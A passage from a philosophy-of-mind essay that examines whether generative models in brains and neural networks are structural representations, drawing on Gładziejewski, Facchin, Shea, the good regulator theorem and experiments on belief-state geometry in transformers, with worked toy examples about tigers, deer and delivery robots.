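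With the second set of values, the robot would sometimes charge a little longer than necessary. With the third, it would charge for only 2 km before the 5 km trip from B to C and stop well short of C, though it would still manage the trip from A to B. Ordinary maps are also accurate enough for some journeys and not for others. If representation required isomorphism, a map with one misplaced church would not match the town at all. Gładziejewski therefore counts the weakness of the definition as an advantage, since he expects generative models to be selective and idealised too.

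The definition is weak enough to allow for partial accuracy, but this also makes resemblance easy to achieve, because matching a few elements under one relation satisfies it. The definition sets no point at which a bad representation of the road stops representing it. Bartels holds that a suitably weakened homomorphism can accommodate misrepresentation, but Pero and Suárez (2016) argue in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism* that it can't.

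How much resemblance a representation needs depends on its use. Gładziejewski observes that an architect planning a housing estate needs a more detailed map than a tourist, who would find the extra detail a nuisance. Use may even decide whether a mismatch is an error. A typical underground railway diagram shows the order of the stations and where the lines cross, but distorts the distances between them. Those distortions are harmless to a passenger changing trains, but they could mislead someone deciding whether to walk to the next station.

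## What in a generative model is supposed to resemble the world

Gładziejewski has to say which features of a generative model match which features of the world, because a model of a jungle with tigers in it isn't laid out like the jungle. Someone also has to identify what in a brain has those features of the model, and Facchin argues that nobody has done so.

### Likelihoods, dynamics and priors

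Gładziejewski imagines a creature whose model has only two levels, a sensory level that registers input and a hidden level that predicts it. He thinks the hidden level resembles the world in its likelihoods, its dynamics and its priors.

Suppose the creature lives among tigers and deer. A diagram of its model has four circles, or nodes. "Tiger nearby" and "deer running" are at the hidden level, and "roar" and "hoofbeats" are at the sensory level. Arrows run from the tiger to the roar and from the deer to the hoofbeats. Another runs from the tiger to the deer, because deer tend to run in the minute after a tiger turns up. Statisticians call such a diagram a Bayesian network when it includes probabilities. The probabilities in this example are invented.

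| Feature of the model | Values in this example | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods | A roar has probability 0.5 with a tiger nearby and 0.01 without; hoofbeats have probability 0.8 if deer are running and 0 if not | How tigers and deer affect the creature's senses |
| Dynamics | Deer run in the next minute with probability 0.9 if a tiger is nearby and 0.1 if not | How tigers affect deer |
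| Priors | A tiger is nearby with probability 0.1 | How often tigers are about |

Before the creature hears anything, its model gives hoofbeats in the next minute a probability of about 0.14. A roar raises the probability of a tiger from 0.1 to about 0.85 and the probability of hoofbeats to about 0.62. No arrow joins the roar to the hoofbeats, so the model can infer one from the other only through the tiger and the deer.

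The prediction will be good if all three sets of numbers match the jungle. If the local deer ignore tigers, the creature will expect hoofbeats that don't come. If tigers are ten times rarer than the prior implies, a roar should raise the probability of a tiger only to about 0.34, and the creature will run away more often than it needs to.

### Which quantities a brain needs

Wiese (2016), in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, agrees that generative models are structural representations but thinks this list includes more than the theory requires. A system can carry out Bayesian inference without containing the value of any probability. For instance, the rule that updated the estimated distance of the tiger in the fog used only an old estimate, a new reading and two variances. A statistician has to assume a prior and a likelihood of a certain shape to derive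 the rule, but a system can follow it without encoding either. Wiese regards it as an open problem how brains approximate Bayesian inference, if they do.

What a predictive system does need, on his account, is a functional relation between causes and signals:

s = g(c) + ω

Here s is the sensory signal, c the hidden causes, and ω unpredictable noise. The function g turns an estimate of the causes into a prediction, such as how loud a tiger's roar will be from 11 metres away. Similar relations hold among the hidden variables over time. Wiese finds the resemblance in these relations, since ideally the same equations could describe changes in the world and changes in brain activity. This amendment keeps Gładziejewski's dynamics and replaces his explicit likelihoods with g. The priors may have no variables of their own and be present only in how estimates respond to input.

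Wiese also adopts a distinction between mathematical and cognitive contents from the philosopher Frances Egan. When a customer buys an apple for 1 euro and a pear for 1 euro, a cash register enters a state for 1, another state for 1, and then a state for 2. These numbers are the mathematical contents of its states. The price of the apple, the price of the pear and the amount due are their cognitive contents. If the same machine were used to add up visitors coming through two doors, its states could have the same mathematical contents but different cognitive ones.

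Egan thinks that cognitive contents depend partly on what we want to explain. Wiese doesn't commit to this, but insists that mathematical contents limit the cognitive contents we can sensibly assign. For example, the register adds, so we can't say that it doubles the price of the first item, even though doubling would give the right total here. He thinks that most predictive models are still too general to impose tight limits. Their estimates, predictions and prediction errors also appear in Rick Grush's emulation theory, in which the brain predicts the sensory results of its own movements. Wiese expects tighter limits from more detailed models, and from what predictive processing adds about attention and action.

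The tiger diagram shows how loose the limits can be, because we can relabel the tiger as a fire and the roar as crackling without changing any of the numbers.

### A graph is not a vehicle

If its numbers are right, the diagram matches the creature's surroundings. Facchin objects that a match between a diagram and the world is the wrong kind of match:

1. A structural representation is a vehicle that resembles its target, and a vehicle has to be concrete.
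2. Gładziejewski supports the claim of resemblance by treating the generative model as a Bayesian network, which is a graph whose nodes and arrows correspond to variables and relations in the world.
3. A graph is a mathematical object, a set of nodes together with a set of edges, and so isn't concrete.
4. The argument therefore doesn't show that any vehicle resembles the world.

Facchin argues that the same difficulty would prevent the graph from guiding what an animal does, even if its resemblance to the world were the right kind. An animal can exploit a resemblance only if the relations inside its model affect its processing, and sets of nodes have no effect on neurons.

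Facchin concludes that the claim about generative models is unjustified, but allows that it may be true. This seems fair, since Gładziejewski says that how nervous tissue encodes likelihoods, dynamics and priors is partly an open question, and leaves the details to others. It is legitimate to describe a vehicle as a graph. A transport planner can describe a printed railway map this way, and anyone can check the description against the ink. For a generative model in the brain, someone has to check the description against the nervous tissue.

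One repair is to find the graph in the cortex. If the cortex resembles the graph and the graph resembles the world, the cortex seems to resemble the world too. Neuroscientists have mapped Bayesian graphs onto cortical circuits, but Facchin points out that these graphs show how predictions and errors pass between groups of cells and contain nothing corresponding to tigers or deer. They also presuppose that the cells have representations to make inferences with, so using them to prove that such representations exist would be circular. He accepts that a graph of some specific part of the world could make this repair work, but in 2021 he knew of none in the predictive processing literature.

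Such a graph would also need care, because the cortex and the world might each resemble only part of it. If they match different parts, we can't infer that the cortex resembles the world. Both must match the same nodes and arrows.

### Weights that store many things at once

Artificial neural networks look more promising, because they are graphs that also roughly describe physical machinery. Some, such as Helmholtz machines, learn generative models. Researchers often say that such a network encodes its model in its weights, the strengths of its connections. Facchin replies that weights typically store information in superposition, with the same weights holding information about many things.

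Suppose a network predicts how loud something will be by multiplying the activity of each of its two hidden units by a weight and adding the results. The activities are (1, 1) for a tiger and (1, −1) for a plush toy. With weights of 2 and 1, the network predicts a loudness of 3 for the tiger and 1 for the toy. Neither weight stores the loudness of either the tiger or the toy. If the first weight changes to 2.5, the predictions become 3.5 and 1.5, so both are now wrong. In a network this small, we can interpret the weights as the average of the two loudnesses and half the difference between them. With thousands of causes and millions of weights, there may be no such interpretation.

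O'Brien and Opie pair the elements of a vehicle one-to-one with those of its target, but a weight that contributes to many predictions has no obvious partner in the target. Facchin would relax the definition to let several elements of a vehicle stand for one thing, but not to let one element stand for several. If a single dot on a plan stood for both the station and the hospital, placing the dot beside the river would be accurate if either building was there, so the plan would mean only that one or the other is beside the river.

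Since the definition requires only some elements to match, a defender could leave the weights out and look for a match in the network's activity. Facchin replies that learning changes the weights and makes the network more accurate, so if its accuracy consists in resemblance, the weights must be among the things that resemble the world. This doesn't follow, because changing the weights changes which activity occurs, and the activity can come to match the world better even if no weight matches anything. Similarly, adjusting a printing press, which is not part of the map it prints, may make the map more accurate.

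### Activation spaces and whole brains

The philosopher Paul Churchland's state-space semantics is the best-known attempt to find the resemblance in a network's activity. The activation space of a network layer is the space of its possible activity patterns, with one dimension per unit. Churchland holds that training organises this space so that it resembles the domain the network has learned about. In a layer of two units, for instance, tigers might produce activity near (0.8, 0.8), lions near (0.9, 0.7) and teapots near (0.1, 0.2), so that similar things produce nearby patterns. The search for world-like geometry in language models relies on the same idea.

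Facchin accepts that an activation space may resemble what a network has learned about, and even that this resemblance may determine the content of each pattern. But the space, like the graph, is a mathematical object and so can't be a vehicle. Only one pattern physically occurs in the layer at a time, and the pattern (0.8, 0.8) doesn't on its own have the structure of anything in the jungle.

A whole brain is certainly concrete. Facchin quotes Friston's example of the visual cortex, where separate pathways process what a thing is and where it is. We would expect this separation if the brain's anatomy reflects causal structure, with independent causes encoded in separate places. Facchin accepts the resemblance but thinks it gives Gładziejewski's account little support. Scientists use "representation" for states of the brain rather than the whole brain, and a single representation of the world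 would do little to help a psychologist explain why someone mistook a toy for a tiger. Gładziejewski also requires that a vehicle be able to work in its target's absence, which a whole brain could never do because it is always in causal contact with the world.

### Activity patterns and the transitions between them

Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, look for the structure in what patterns of activity cause. The pattern for "dog" causes a prediction of barking at a lower level, and this influence acts as a likelihood. Other influences act as priors, for example by making the "dog" pattern more likely in the country than in town. The whole network of influences resembles the network of causes in the outside world. Kiefer and Hohwy compare these influences to everyday inferences, such as from rain to wet streets, which track how things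 go in the world.

On this account, a pattern has content only because of its place in the network. Kiefer and Hohwy see this as close to functional-role theories, which hold that a state's content depends on what it does inside the system. They think a network represents, first of all, a possible world with a certain causal structure, which lets them treat imagination and perception alike. They treat how well that world matches the actual one as a separate question and propose a measure for it.

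Facchin agrees that this improves on Friston's anatomical resemblance, because the elements are now states of the kind that scientists call representations. But he raises three objections:

- The vehicle is still the whole brain, or at least the whole cortex. In a dream, single patterns may occur without the things they represent, but the brain is still in contact with the world.
- Inferences operate on representations. If the causal relations among patterns are part of the representation, they can't also be inferences.
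- If a pattern's role inside the brain determines its content, it would have that content even if the network resembled nothing. The resemblance then seems redundant.

A defender could draw on Churchland and on Kiefer and Hohwy, and take the vehicle to be the set of activity patterns that one particular network can actually enter, together with the physical transitions between them. This would work rather like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Turning the handle moves metal planets round a metal sun at relative speeds that match those of the real planets. The orrery is in only one arrangement at a time, but its sequence of arrangements can still match the motions of the planets. A gear that drives several of its planets needn't correspond to anything in the sky.

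This largely answers the objection about superposed weights. The weights determine which pattern leads to which, as the gears determine how the metal planets move, so each weight doesn't have to be paired with something outside the network. The objection that activation spaces are abstract is also much weaker, because the transitions are physical events, whereas an activation space includes even combinations of values that the network never reaches. But most of the patterns aren't occurring at any given moment. The network is only disposed to pass from one to another, while all of a street plan is on the table at once. Someone who thinks that every part of a vehicle must be physically present could therefore still object.

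The transitions are also suited to guiding action because they help produce the system's next state. By contrast, a distance between two points in activation space may have no effect unless later processing responds to it. Because the transition relation is causal, a theorist can't invent it to produce a match, as one can in Newman's examples.

The objection about inference seems weaker. The lines on a railway map are part of the map, and tracing a route along them is a way of using it. Similarly, a standing disposition to pass from "tiger nearby" to "deer running" can be part of the vehicle, and passing from one to the other on a particular occasion can be a step in an inference.

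Whether a vehicle can work in its target's absence depends on the vehicle's size. A network that models tigers and deer could keep running when there are none about, but the whole cortex can't lose contact with the whole world. So a defender has to say which network is the vehicle and which part of the world is its target. Facchin thinks the literature is little help with this, because researchers apply the word "model" to the whole brain, to connections, to single levels of the cortical hierarchy and even to the spinal cord.

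If the vehicle includes transitions between states, ordinary computers seem to contain structural representations too. When a laptop runs the tiger network, the states that encode the tiger affect the states that encode the deer. This challenges Facchin's conclusion that a system can run a useful generative model without resembling its target. He argues that computers can run generative models with arbitrary symbols, which philosophers usually contrast with structural representations. Kiefer and Hohwy report that O'Brien and Opie distinguish their theory from functional-role theories by appealing to physical relations among vehicles instead of causal ones. That might exclude the laptop, though Kiefer and Hohwy see no obvious reason why physical relations shouldn't include causal ones.

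The objection that resemblance is redundant remains. The tiger network would have the same transitions in a jungle where deer ran from fires and fires crackled as often as tigers roar. If the transitions alone determine content, the network is no more about tigers than about fires. If the match with the world determines content, the network matches both jungles equally well. Something else must then connect it with the jungle its owner lives in, such as how it learned or what its owner succeeds in doing with it.

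## Whether good prediction requires a model that resembles the causes

If learning to predict always gave a network the causal structure of its surroundings, its history would help to explain why it is about one jungle and not another. Gładziejewski reports an argument, which he credits to an anonymous reviewer, that successful prediction does require a model with this structure. Reducing prediction error amounts to raising the evidence for a model, which is the probability the model gives to the input. Because the world's causal structure produces the input, a system that keeps reducing its error will necessarily end up with a model whose structure matches the world's. If this is right, a defender of structural resemblance could infer the resemblance from the brain's success at prediction, without first finding it in nervous tissue.

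### Different causes, same predictions

Suppose a creature notices each minute whether deer run (X) and whether monkeys call (Y). Each happens in half of all minutes, and in 80% of minutes either both happen or neither does. So the probability is 0.4 for both, 0.4 for neither, and 0.1 for each one alone.

Running deer may set the monkeys calling, or the calls may startle the deer. A model of the first possibility, X → Y, gives running a probability of 0.5, and gives a call a probability of 0.8 if the deer run and 0.2 if they don't. The probability of both is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the other three figures also come out right. A model of the second, Y → X, gives a call a probability of 0.5, and gives running a probability of 0.8 after a call and 0.2 without one. The probability of both is again 0.4, and the other three figures are also the same. The two models give the same probability to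 every possible record of deer and monkeys, so they have the same evidence however long the record is.

A model in which neither animal affects the other predicts just as well. Suppose wind that the creature can't feel blows in half of all minutes and disturbs both species. If each species has a probability of about 0.89 of being active when the wind blows, and the same probability of being quiet when it doesn't, both will be active or both quiet 80% of the time.

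Gładziejewski, following Hohwy, accepts that a false hypothesis can predict well for a while, but expects its average error over many encounters to be larger than a true one's. That is plausible for someone who mistakes a tiger for a toy. In the deer and monkey case, more watching doesn't help. More precise timing might, since the deer's running can't cause calls that always start before it. But the calls might not cause the running either, because the wind might reach the monkeys first. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out more generally that nobody can recover the direction of causation from the joint probabilities of two variables without further assumptions about how the causes work.

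A model can also predict well without representing causes. In the earlier network of tigers and deer, the probability of hoofbeats in the next minute was about 0.62 after a roar and about 0.11 without one. A list of those two numbers predicts hoofbeats from the last minute's sound as well as the network does, with no variable for tigers or deer. If tigers linger, the list becomes impractical because it needs an entry for every sequence of roars and silences. A variable that summarizes the past takes much less storage, which is a better reason to expect something like hidden causes in a predictive model than the need for low error alone.

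### Seeing and doing

The creature can learn more if it can imitate a monkey's call well enough to fool the deer. Statisticians write do(Y = 1) for an intervention that sets Y to 1 regardless of its usual causes. To work out the effect, they delete the part of the model that normally determines Y and keep the rest. In X → Y, this deletes the deer's influence on calls, so the deer still run with probability 0.5. In Y → X, it deletes only the original probability of a call, so the deer run with probability 0.8.

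| Structure | Deer run, given that monkeys call | Deer run, if the creature makes the call | Monkeys call, if the creature chases the deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Y → X | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Wind causes both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the creature calls ten times and the deer run eight times, that result is about seven times as probable under Y → X as under X → Y. The creature still learns the outcome through its senses, so the test stays within its evidence. But it has to call at times unrelated to what the deer are doing. If it calls only when it sees them running, calls and running will coincide whatever the cause. Calling also can't distinguish X → Y from the wind. To do that, the creature has to chase the deer. It can't change some causes at all, such as the wind.

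Because predictive processing includes active inference, the reviewer's argument is stronger for an animal than for a system that only observes. But low error alone doesn't guarantee the right interventions, since an animal in a silent burrow may predict its input almost perfectly and learn nothing about deer.

### The good regulator theorem

People who think successful control requires a model often cite *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does. Conant and Ashby claim that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates.

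Their proof supports much less, as John Wentworth explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). They measure success by the entropy of the outcome, which is low when the outcome is predictable. If a regulator sometimes produces different outcomes from the same state of the system, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of them is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome from each state. If several responses would produce that outcome, the simplest optimal regulator always uses the same one. Its response is then a function of the system's state, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

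Suppose a caretaker keeps a hall at a steady temperature by always shutting the door, which works in every kind of weather. Under the good regulator theorem, this policy counts as a model of the weather because it is a function of the weather, even though the function is constant. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, which no system confined to its evidence does. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) likewise finds the theorem of little use for neural networks because its premises are so unlikely to hold in practice.

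Wentworth proves another theorem, in which the regulator must store something like a model. The regulator receives some data, keeps a summary, and only then learns which of many tasks it faces. The tasks are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states would change the best action in at least one of them. If the regulator acts optimally and stores as little as possible, two sets of data must produce the same summary exactly when they lead to the same posterior distribution over those states.

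In the earlier example, the probability of a tiger was about 0.67 after one silent minute and 0.51 after two. A creature whose only task is to flee when a tiger is more likely than not could store both as "flee". But if it might have to decide whether to cross the clearing for anything from a berry to a week's food, it has to store them differently, because for some rewards crossing is worth the risk at 0.51 but not at 0.67.

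This theorem concerns the regulator's internal states, but it doesn't restrict how they encode the posterior. Similar probabilities needn't be stored as similar states. The creature could store 0.67 as state 7, 0.51 as state 2 and 0.34 as state 5, as long as its later processing decodes them correctly. So the theorem guarantees that the regulator's states carry information about the system, but not that they have the resemblance to it that a theory of structural representation needs.

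In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but change what having one means. They show that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently as input arrives. These beliefs may be trivial, as the caretaker's presumably are. They also depend partly on the observer, who decides what goal the system has, although the patterns in its behaviour that permit the interpretation are real. This doesn't answer Ramsey's job description challenge, because an observer can interpret a system this way even if nothing in it works as a stand-in for the environment.

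### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Two more recent results from researchers at Google DeepMind use a more demanding notion of a model. Richens and Everitt consider an agent whose decision doesn't affect the things it is deciding about, such as someone placing a bet. The agent is told how interventions have changed its surroundings and must do well without further practice. Suppose it chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions, which are changes to a variable that don't depend on the values of other variables. For almost all such tasks, an observer could then use the agent's choices to work out the complete causal graph, with its probabilities, of everything that influences the payoff. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the observer could work out an approximate graph, which may lack the weakest causal links.

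The creature's bets on the deer can reveal whether monkey calls make them run. The creature wins fruit for guessing correctly whether the deer will run. With probability p, a loudspeaker plays a convincing monkey call, and otherwise a fence keeps the deer still. The creature knows p. If calls make deer run, the deer will run with probability 0.8p, and the creature should bet on running once p exceeds 0.625. If calls have no effect, the probability is 0.5p, and betting on running is never the better choice. So an observer who sees the creature switch its bet at 0.625 can calculate that a call makes the deer run with probability 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

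The creature could, however, play this game perfectly by storing only the number 0.625. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires success across far more interventions, so a single number wouldn't be enough. But the theorem still shows only that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing, contains the same information as a causal model. The policy need not have a part for each variable or a connection for each arrow.

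The theorem also works against the reviewer's argument. An agent can't be this robust unless its training data and built-in assumptions determine the causal structure. In the deer and monkey example, watching alone doesn't determine it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow the agent's actions to change its surroundings, and ask what it needs in order to reach many different goals. They assume a finite environment whose state the agent sees completely, and whose probabilities stay the same. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps. The agent's chance of reaching any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices, an observer can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

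√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.8. An observer offers the agent a choice between two goals. In the first, the door must open more than k times in 50 presses, and in the second, it must open k times or fewer. A competent agent will switch from the first goal to the second when k is around 40, so the observer can estimate the probability as 40/50, or 0.8. With δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.084 for goals of 51 steps and 0.027 for goals of 501 steps.

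Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula did not guarantee that the recovered model would be accurate. But the model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents pursuing only immediate outcomes can choose optimally even when their choices put no limit on what these probabilities could be, so it is the longer goals that make a model necessary.

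This theorem, too, is about a model that an observer can recover from behaviour. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. The theorem also doesn't cover hidden causes, since it applies only when the agent sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of the state.

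Even a perfectly general agent may not need to know whether deer disturb monkeys or monkeys disturb deer. As Richens and colleagues point out, when two variables X and Y change in the same step, an optimal agent needs only the probability of each pair of values after each action, and these probabilities are generally compatible with either causal direction. But if the agent can imitate a monkey, those probabilities include how likely the deer are to respond to the imitation, which is 0.5 or 0.8 depending on the direction. The agent can remain ignorant only of causal structure that none of its actions would reveal.

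### Optimal beliefs in a transformer's activity

The theorems about agents do not establish what a trained predictor is like inside. A branch of physics called computational mechanics studies what optimal prediction requires, and Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* uses it to reassess Conant and Ashby's article. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used computational mechanics to predict what they would find in small transformers, the type of neural network that most language models are built on.

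They trained the transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes. A hidden Markov process moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each move. A simple one emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. An observer who knows this pattern but joins partway through has to infer the current state from the tokens. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, and Bayes' rule updates it after each token.

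| Tokens seen | Process is about to emit 0 / 1 / a random token | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after. A network trained only to predict the next token still benefits from distinguishing them, because it must predict that later token at the next step.

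With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. For Mess3, a process with three such states and three tokens, the belief states of an optimal observer form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3's tokens and recorded its residual stream, a list of 64 numbers at each position that the network's layers successively modify. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of this activity that best matched the belief states. The projection reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

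To test whether a regression with 64 inputs could find any shape they looked for, Shai and colleagues kept the fractal but shuffled which point went with which sequence of tokens. The regression then placed every sequence near the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the regression to 20% of the data, and it worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal emerged only gradually during training. These checks largely answer Newman's worry that some relation will always match, because the researchers specified the relation and the pairing in advance and the match could have failed.

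A second process, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's activity patterns with the distances between the corresponding belief states, and found a close fit (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Distances between next-token predictions fitted much worse (R² = 0.31). The network's activity thus reflected more of the process than its training task directly required. This pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers.

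Shai and colleagues mention two follow-ups. Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted RRXOR perfectly, but the belief states had no such linear arrangement in his network. His result confirms that perfect prediction doesn't require the geometry, though ordinary training seems to produce it anyway, at least in these cases.

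The experiments were small, with 3 to 5 hidden states and 2 or 3 tokens, whereas a language model's vocabulary may have more than 50,000 tokens. The belief states of a process as complex as natural language would need more dimensions than a residual stream has, so a network could at best store them in compressed form. Shai and colleagues found a resemblance inside the network but didn't test whether the network uses the geometry to update its predictions. To show that the network exploits the resemblance, someone would have to change the activity and find that the predictions change accordingly.

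### How much of the causal structure prediction reaches

The fractal matches the beliefs of an ideal observer, and it matches the hidden process only to the extent that those beliefs do. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov processes can produce the same statistics, and expect networks to reflect a minimal one. Suppose the machine that emits 0, 1 and a random token alternates between two fair coins to produce the random token. It then has six hidden states instead of three, but its output has the same statistics, and a network can predict it perfectly without distinguishing between the coins. If one coin favoured 1, the statistics would change, and a good predictor would have to keep track of which coin is next.

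The reviewer's "necessarily" is too strong. To predict as well as possible, a system has to distinguish between pasts that lead to different futures, so a creature whose future depends on whether a tiger is nearby must have states that differ accordingly. But a system can't learn from prediction alone which of several correlated things is the cause, unless it can intervene on them or starts with the right assumptions. Nor can it learn about hidden differences that never affect its input. Predicting well also doesn't determine how the system arranges its states, so even in a perfect predictor, the relations among the states might not match the relations among the causes, as they would in a map.

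A defender of structural representation can accept this, since Gładziejewski never claimed that generative models copy everything. But low prediction error alone doesn't establish even a partial resemblance between a brain's internal states and the causes of its input. To establish one, researchers have to look for the matching relations inside the brain, as Shai and colleagues did in their transformers.

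## Guiding action with a model, in the presence and absence of its target

Finding that relations inside a system match relations outside it does not show that the system uses the match. Nicholas Shea argued in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that a match can help determine what a system represents only if the system uses it. His *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) sets out in detail what using it involves.

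### When a system uses a resemblance

Shea calls a resemblance exploitable if it meets two conditions:

1. The system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among its internal states.
2. The things outside, and the matching relation among them, matter to the tasks that the system performs.

The system exploits the resemblance if the match also helps explain how it performs those tasks. For example, a delivery robot might subtract one internal value from another to find the distance between two towns. This robot would exploit the resemblance because its circuits respond to the difference between the values and its deliveries depend on the distance between the towns.

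Suppose the cell bodies of an animal's neurons differ slightly in hue, from paler to darker, in the same order as the landmarks along its usual path. Even a perfect match would make no difference to the animal, because neurons don't respond to each other's colour. Shea gives the colour of cell bodies as an example of a property that doesn't matter in the rat hippocampus, where processing depends on which cells tend to activate each other. The primary visual cortex is a harder case. Its neurons are laid out in the same arrangement as the areas of the retina they respond to, and neuroscientists still debate whether later processing is sensitive to that arrangement.

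Shea uses "systematically" to mean that processing treats the same relation in the same way wherever it occurs. If the robot drives 3 km when two values differ by 3, it must do so for every such pair. He also requires the relation to exist independently of how later processing responds to the states. Otherwise, a lookup table could give any set of symbols any structure, since we could call two symbols "close" whenever the table lists similar responses to them. This requirement excludes relations much like the invented "tightness" that made any three objects match any three towns.

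Shea also denies that some resemblances that look useful count as structural representations. A honeybee's dance shows other bees the direction of nectar, and similar dances correspond to similar directions, so a slightly inaccurate dance still sends the bees roughly the right way. But a bee acts on one dance without comparing it with others, so Shea concludes that the bees don't exploit the relations among dances. He calls such a set of signals organised, and reserves "structural representation" for cases in which a system uses several related parts together to decide what to do on one occasion. By the same reasoning, an ordinary thermostat has organised states but no structural representation, because its switch responds to one shape of the metal strip at a time. This criterion separates thermostats from maps more clearly than counting the relations in each.

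### Distorting the map

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski propose a test for whether a system exploits a resemblance. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, according to which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, changing X and no other variable would change Y. In their test, X is how closely the internal structure resembles its target, and Y is how well the system performs its task. If the system exploits the resemblance, reducing it should worsen performance, and restoring it should restore performance.

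Suppose a delivery robot serves four depots, A, B, C and D, which stand 0, 3, 8 and 14 km along a straight road. It can't sense the depots, but its map stores a value for each one. To travel between two depots, it subtracts one value from the other, drives that many kilometres and stops. The delivery succeeds if it stops within half a kilometre of the right depot. The robot makes one trip for each of the six pairs of depots. An engineer then distorts its map step by step.

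| Values for A, B, C, D | Average error in the six distances | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10, 16 | 0 km | 6 |
| 2, 5, 12, 16 | 1 km | 3 |
| 2, 4, 12, 16 | 1.5 km | 1 |
| 2, 4, 12, 19 | 2.3 km | 0 |

The engineer should also make a change that leaves the relations intact. If she adds 3 to every value in the first row, the values become 5, 8, 13 and 19, but the differences stay the same and all six trips still succeed. A robot that looked up each pair of values in a table would no longer find its entries. The two kinds of change show that the robot's success depends on the differences between the values, not on the values themselves.

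Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine distorting a rat's internal map of a familiar maze and measuring how well it finds food. They expect its performance to fall in proportion to the distortion. That is probably too strict, since the robot could tolerate errors of less than half a kilometre without failing. They do accept that more resemblance isn't always better. A very detailed map takes longer to use, and a statistical model that fits all the noise in past data predicts new data less accurately.

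Passing the test doesn't make something a representation. A key passes too, because gradually filing down its teeth would make it open its lock less and less reliably. The test is for exploited resemblance, which is only one of the features Gładziejewski requires.

### Whether the resemblance causes anything

No one can change a resemblance without changing one of the things that resemble each other. When the engineer changes the value for C from 10 to 12, the new value makes the motor run longer, and the motor would run just as long if there were no depot at the end of the road. It seems simpler to say that the robot's internal states cause its success and that their resemblance to the road causes nothing. This is a version of an old worry about content. If a representation's physical properties are enough to produce its effects, what it represents seems to have no influence on what happens.

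Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that this confuses what a system does with whether it succeeds. In the robot's case, suppose the company may also move depot C from 8 km to 10 km along the road, which gives four combinations.

| | Depot C at 8 km | Depot C at 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| **Value for C is 10** | 6 successful trips | 3 successful trips |
| **Value for C is 12** | 3 successful trips | 6 successful trips |

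Within each row, the robot has the same internal states and drives the same distances, but its success depends on where the depot is. Changing the value for C from 10 to 12 makes the robot worse at its job in one column and better in the other. Woodward requires a causal relation to be systematic and reasonably stable across circumstances. Success is related in this way to the match with the road, whereas its relation to the value for C is neither systematic nor stable.

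A critic could say that the value and the depot's position jointly cause success, and that "match" is only a name for the combinations that work. This is true in the sense that the match doesn't exert a force on the robot, but grouping the combinations this way lets us predict new ones. If the depot moves to 9 km, the value for C has to be 11. We explain a key's failure in the same way when we say that it doesn't fit the lock.

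However, on this reply, resemblance helps explain only why an action succeeds, not why the system performs it. An animal with an inaccurate map turns left for the same internal reasons as one with an accurate map. Psychologists usually want content to explain the turn as well.

The animal's history can supply part of what is missing. The animal may have kept its way of choosing routes because earlier choices led to food, and those choices may have led to food because its map matched the ground. If so, the earlier match helps to explain why it turns left today. Shea explains rats' navigation similarly, arguing that learning stabilised how they choose routes partly because their maps matched the ground.

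Neither argument shows that content is a cause, unless content consists at least partly in the resemblance. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think it does, and they intend their account to rule out the view that talk of representation is only a convenient way to describe the mechanism. Someone who holds that view could accept both tables and say that they concern only resemblance, not content.

### What counts as success

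Stopping at the right depot counts as success for the robot because its designers built it to do that. Nobody designed the brain, so we need another way to identify its tasks. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski tie success to the capacity that a mechanism underlies and accept any scientifically respectable way of measuring it. Shea gives a more detailed account, in which a task function is roughly an outcome that a system produces robustly and that some earlier process has stabilised.

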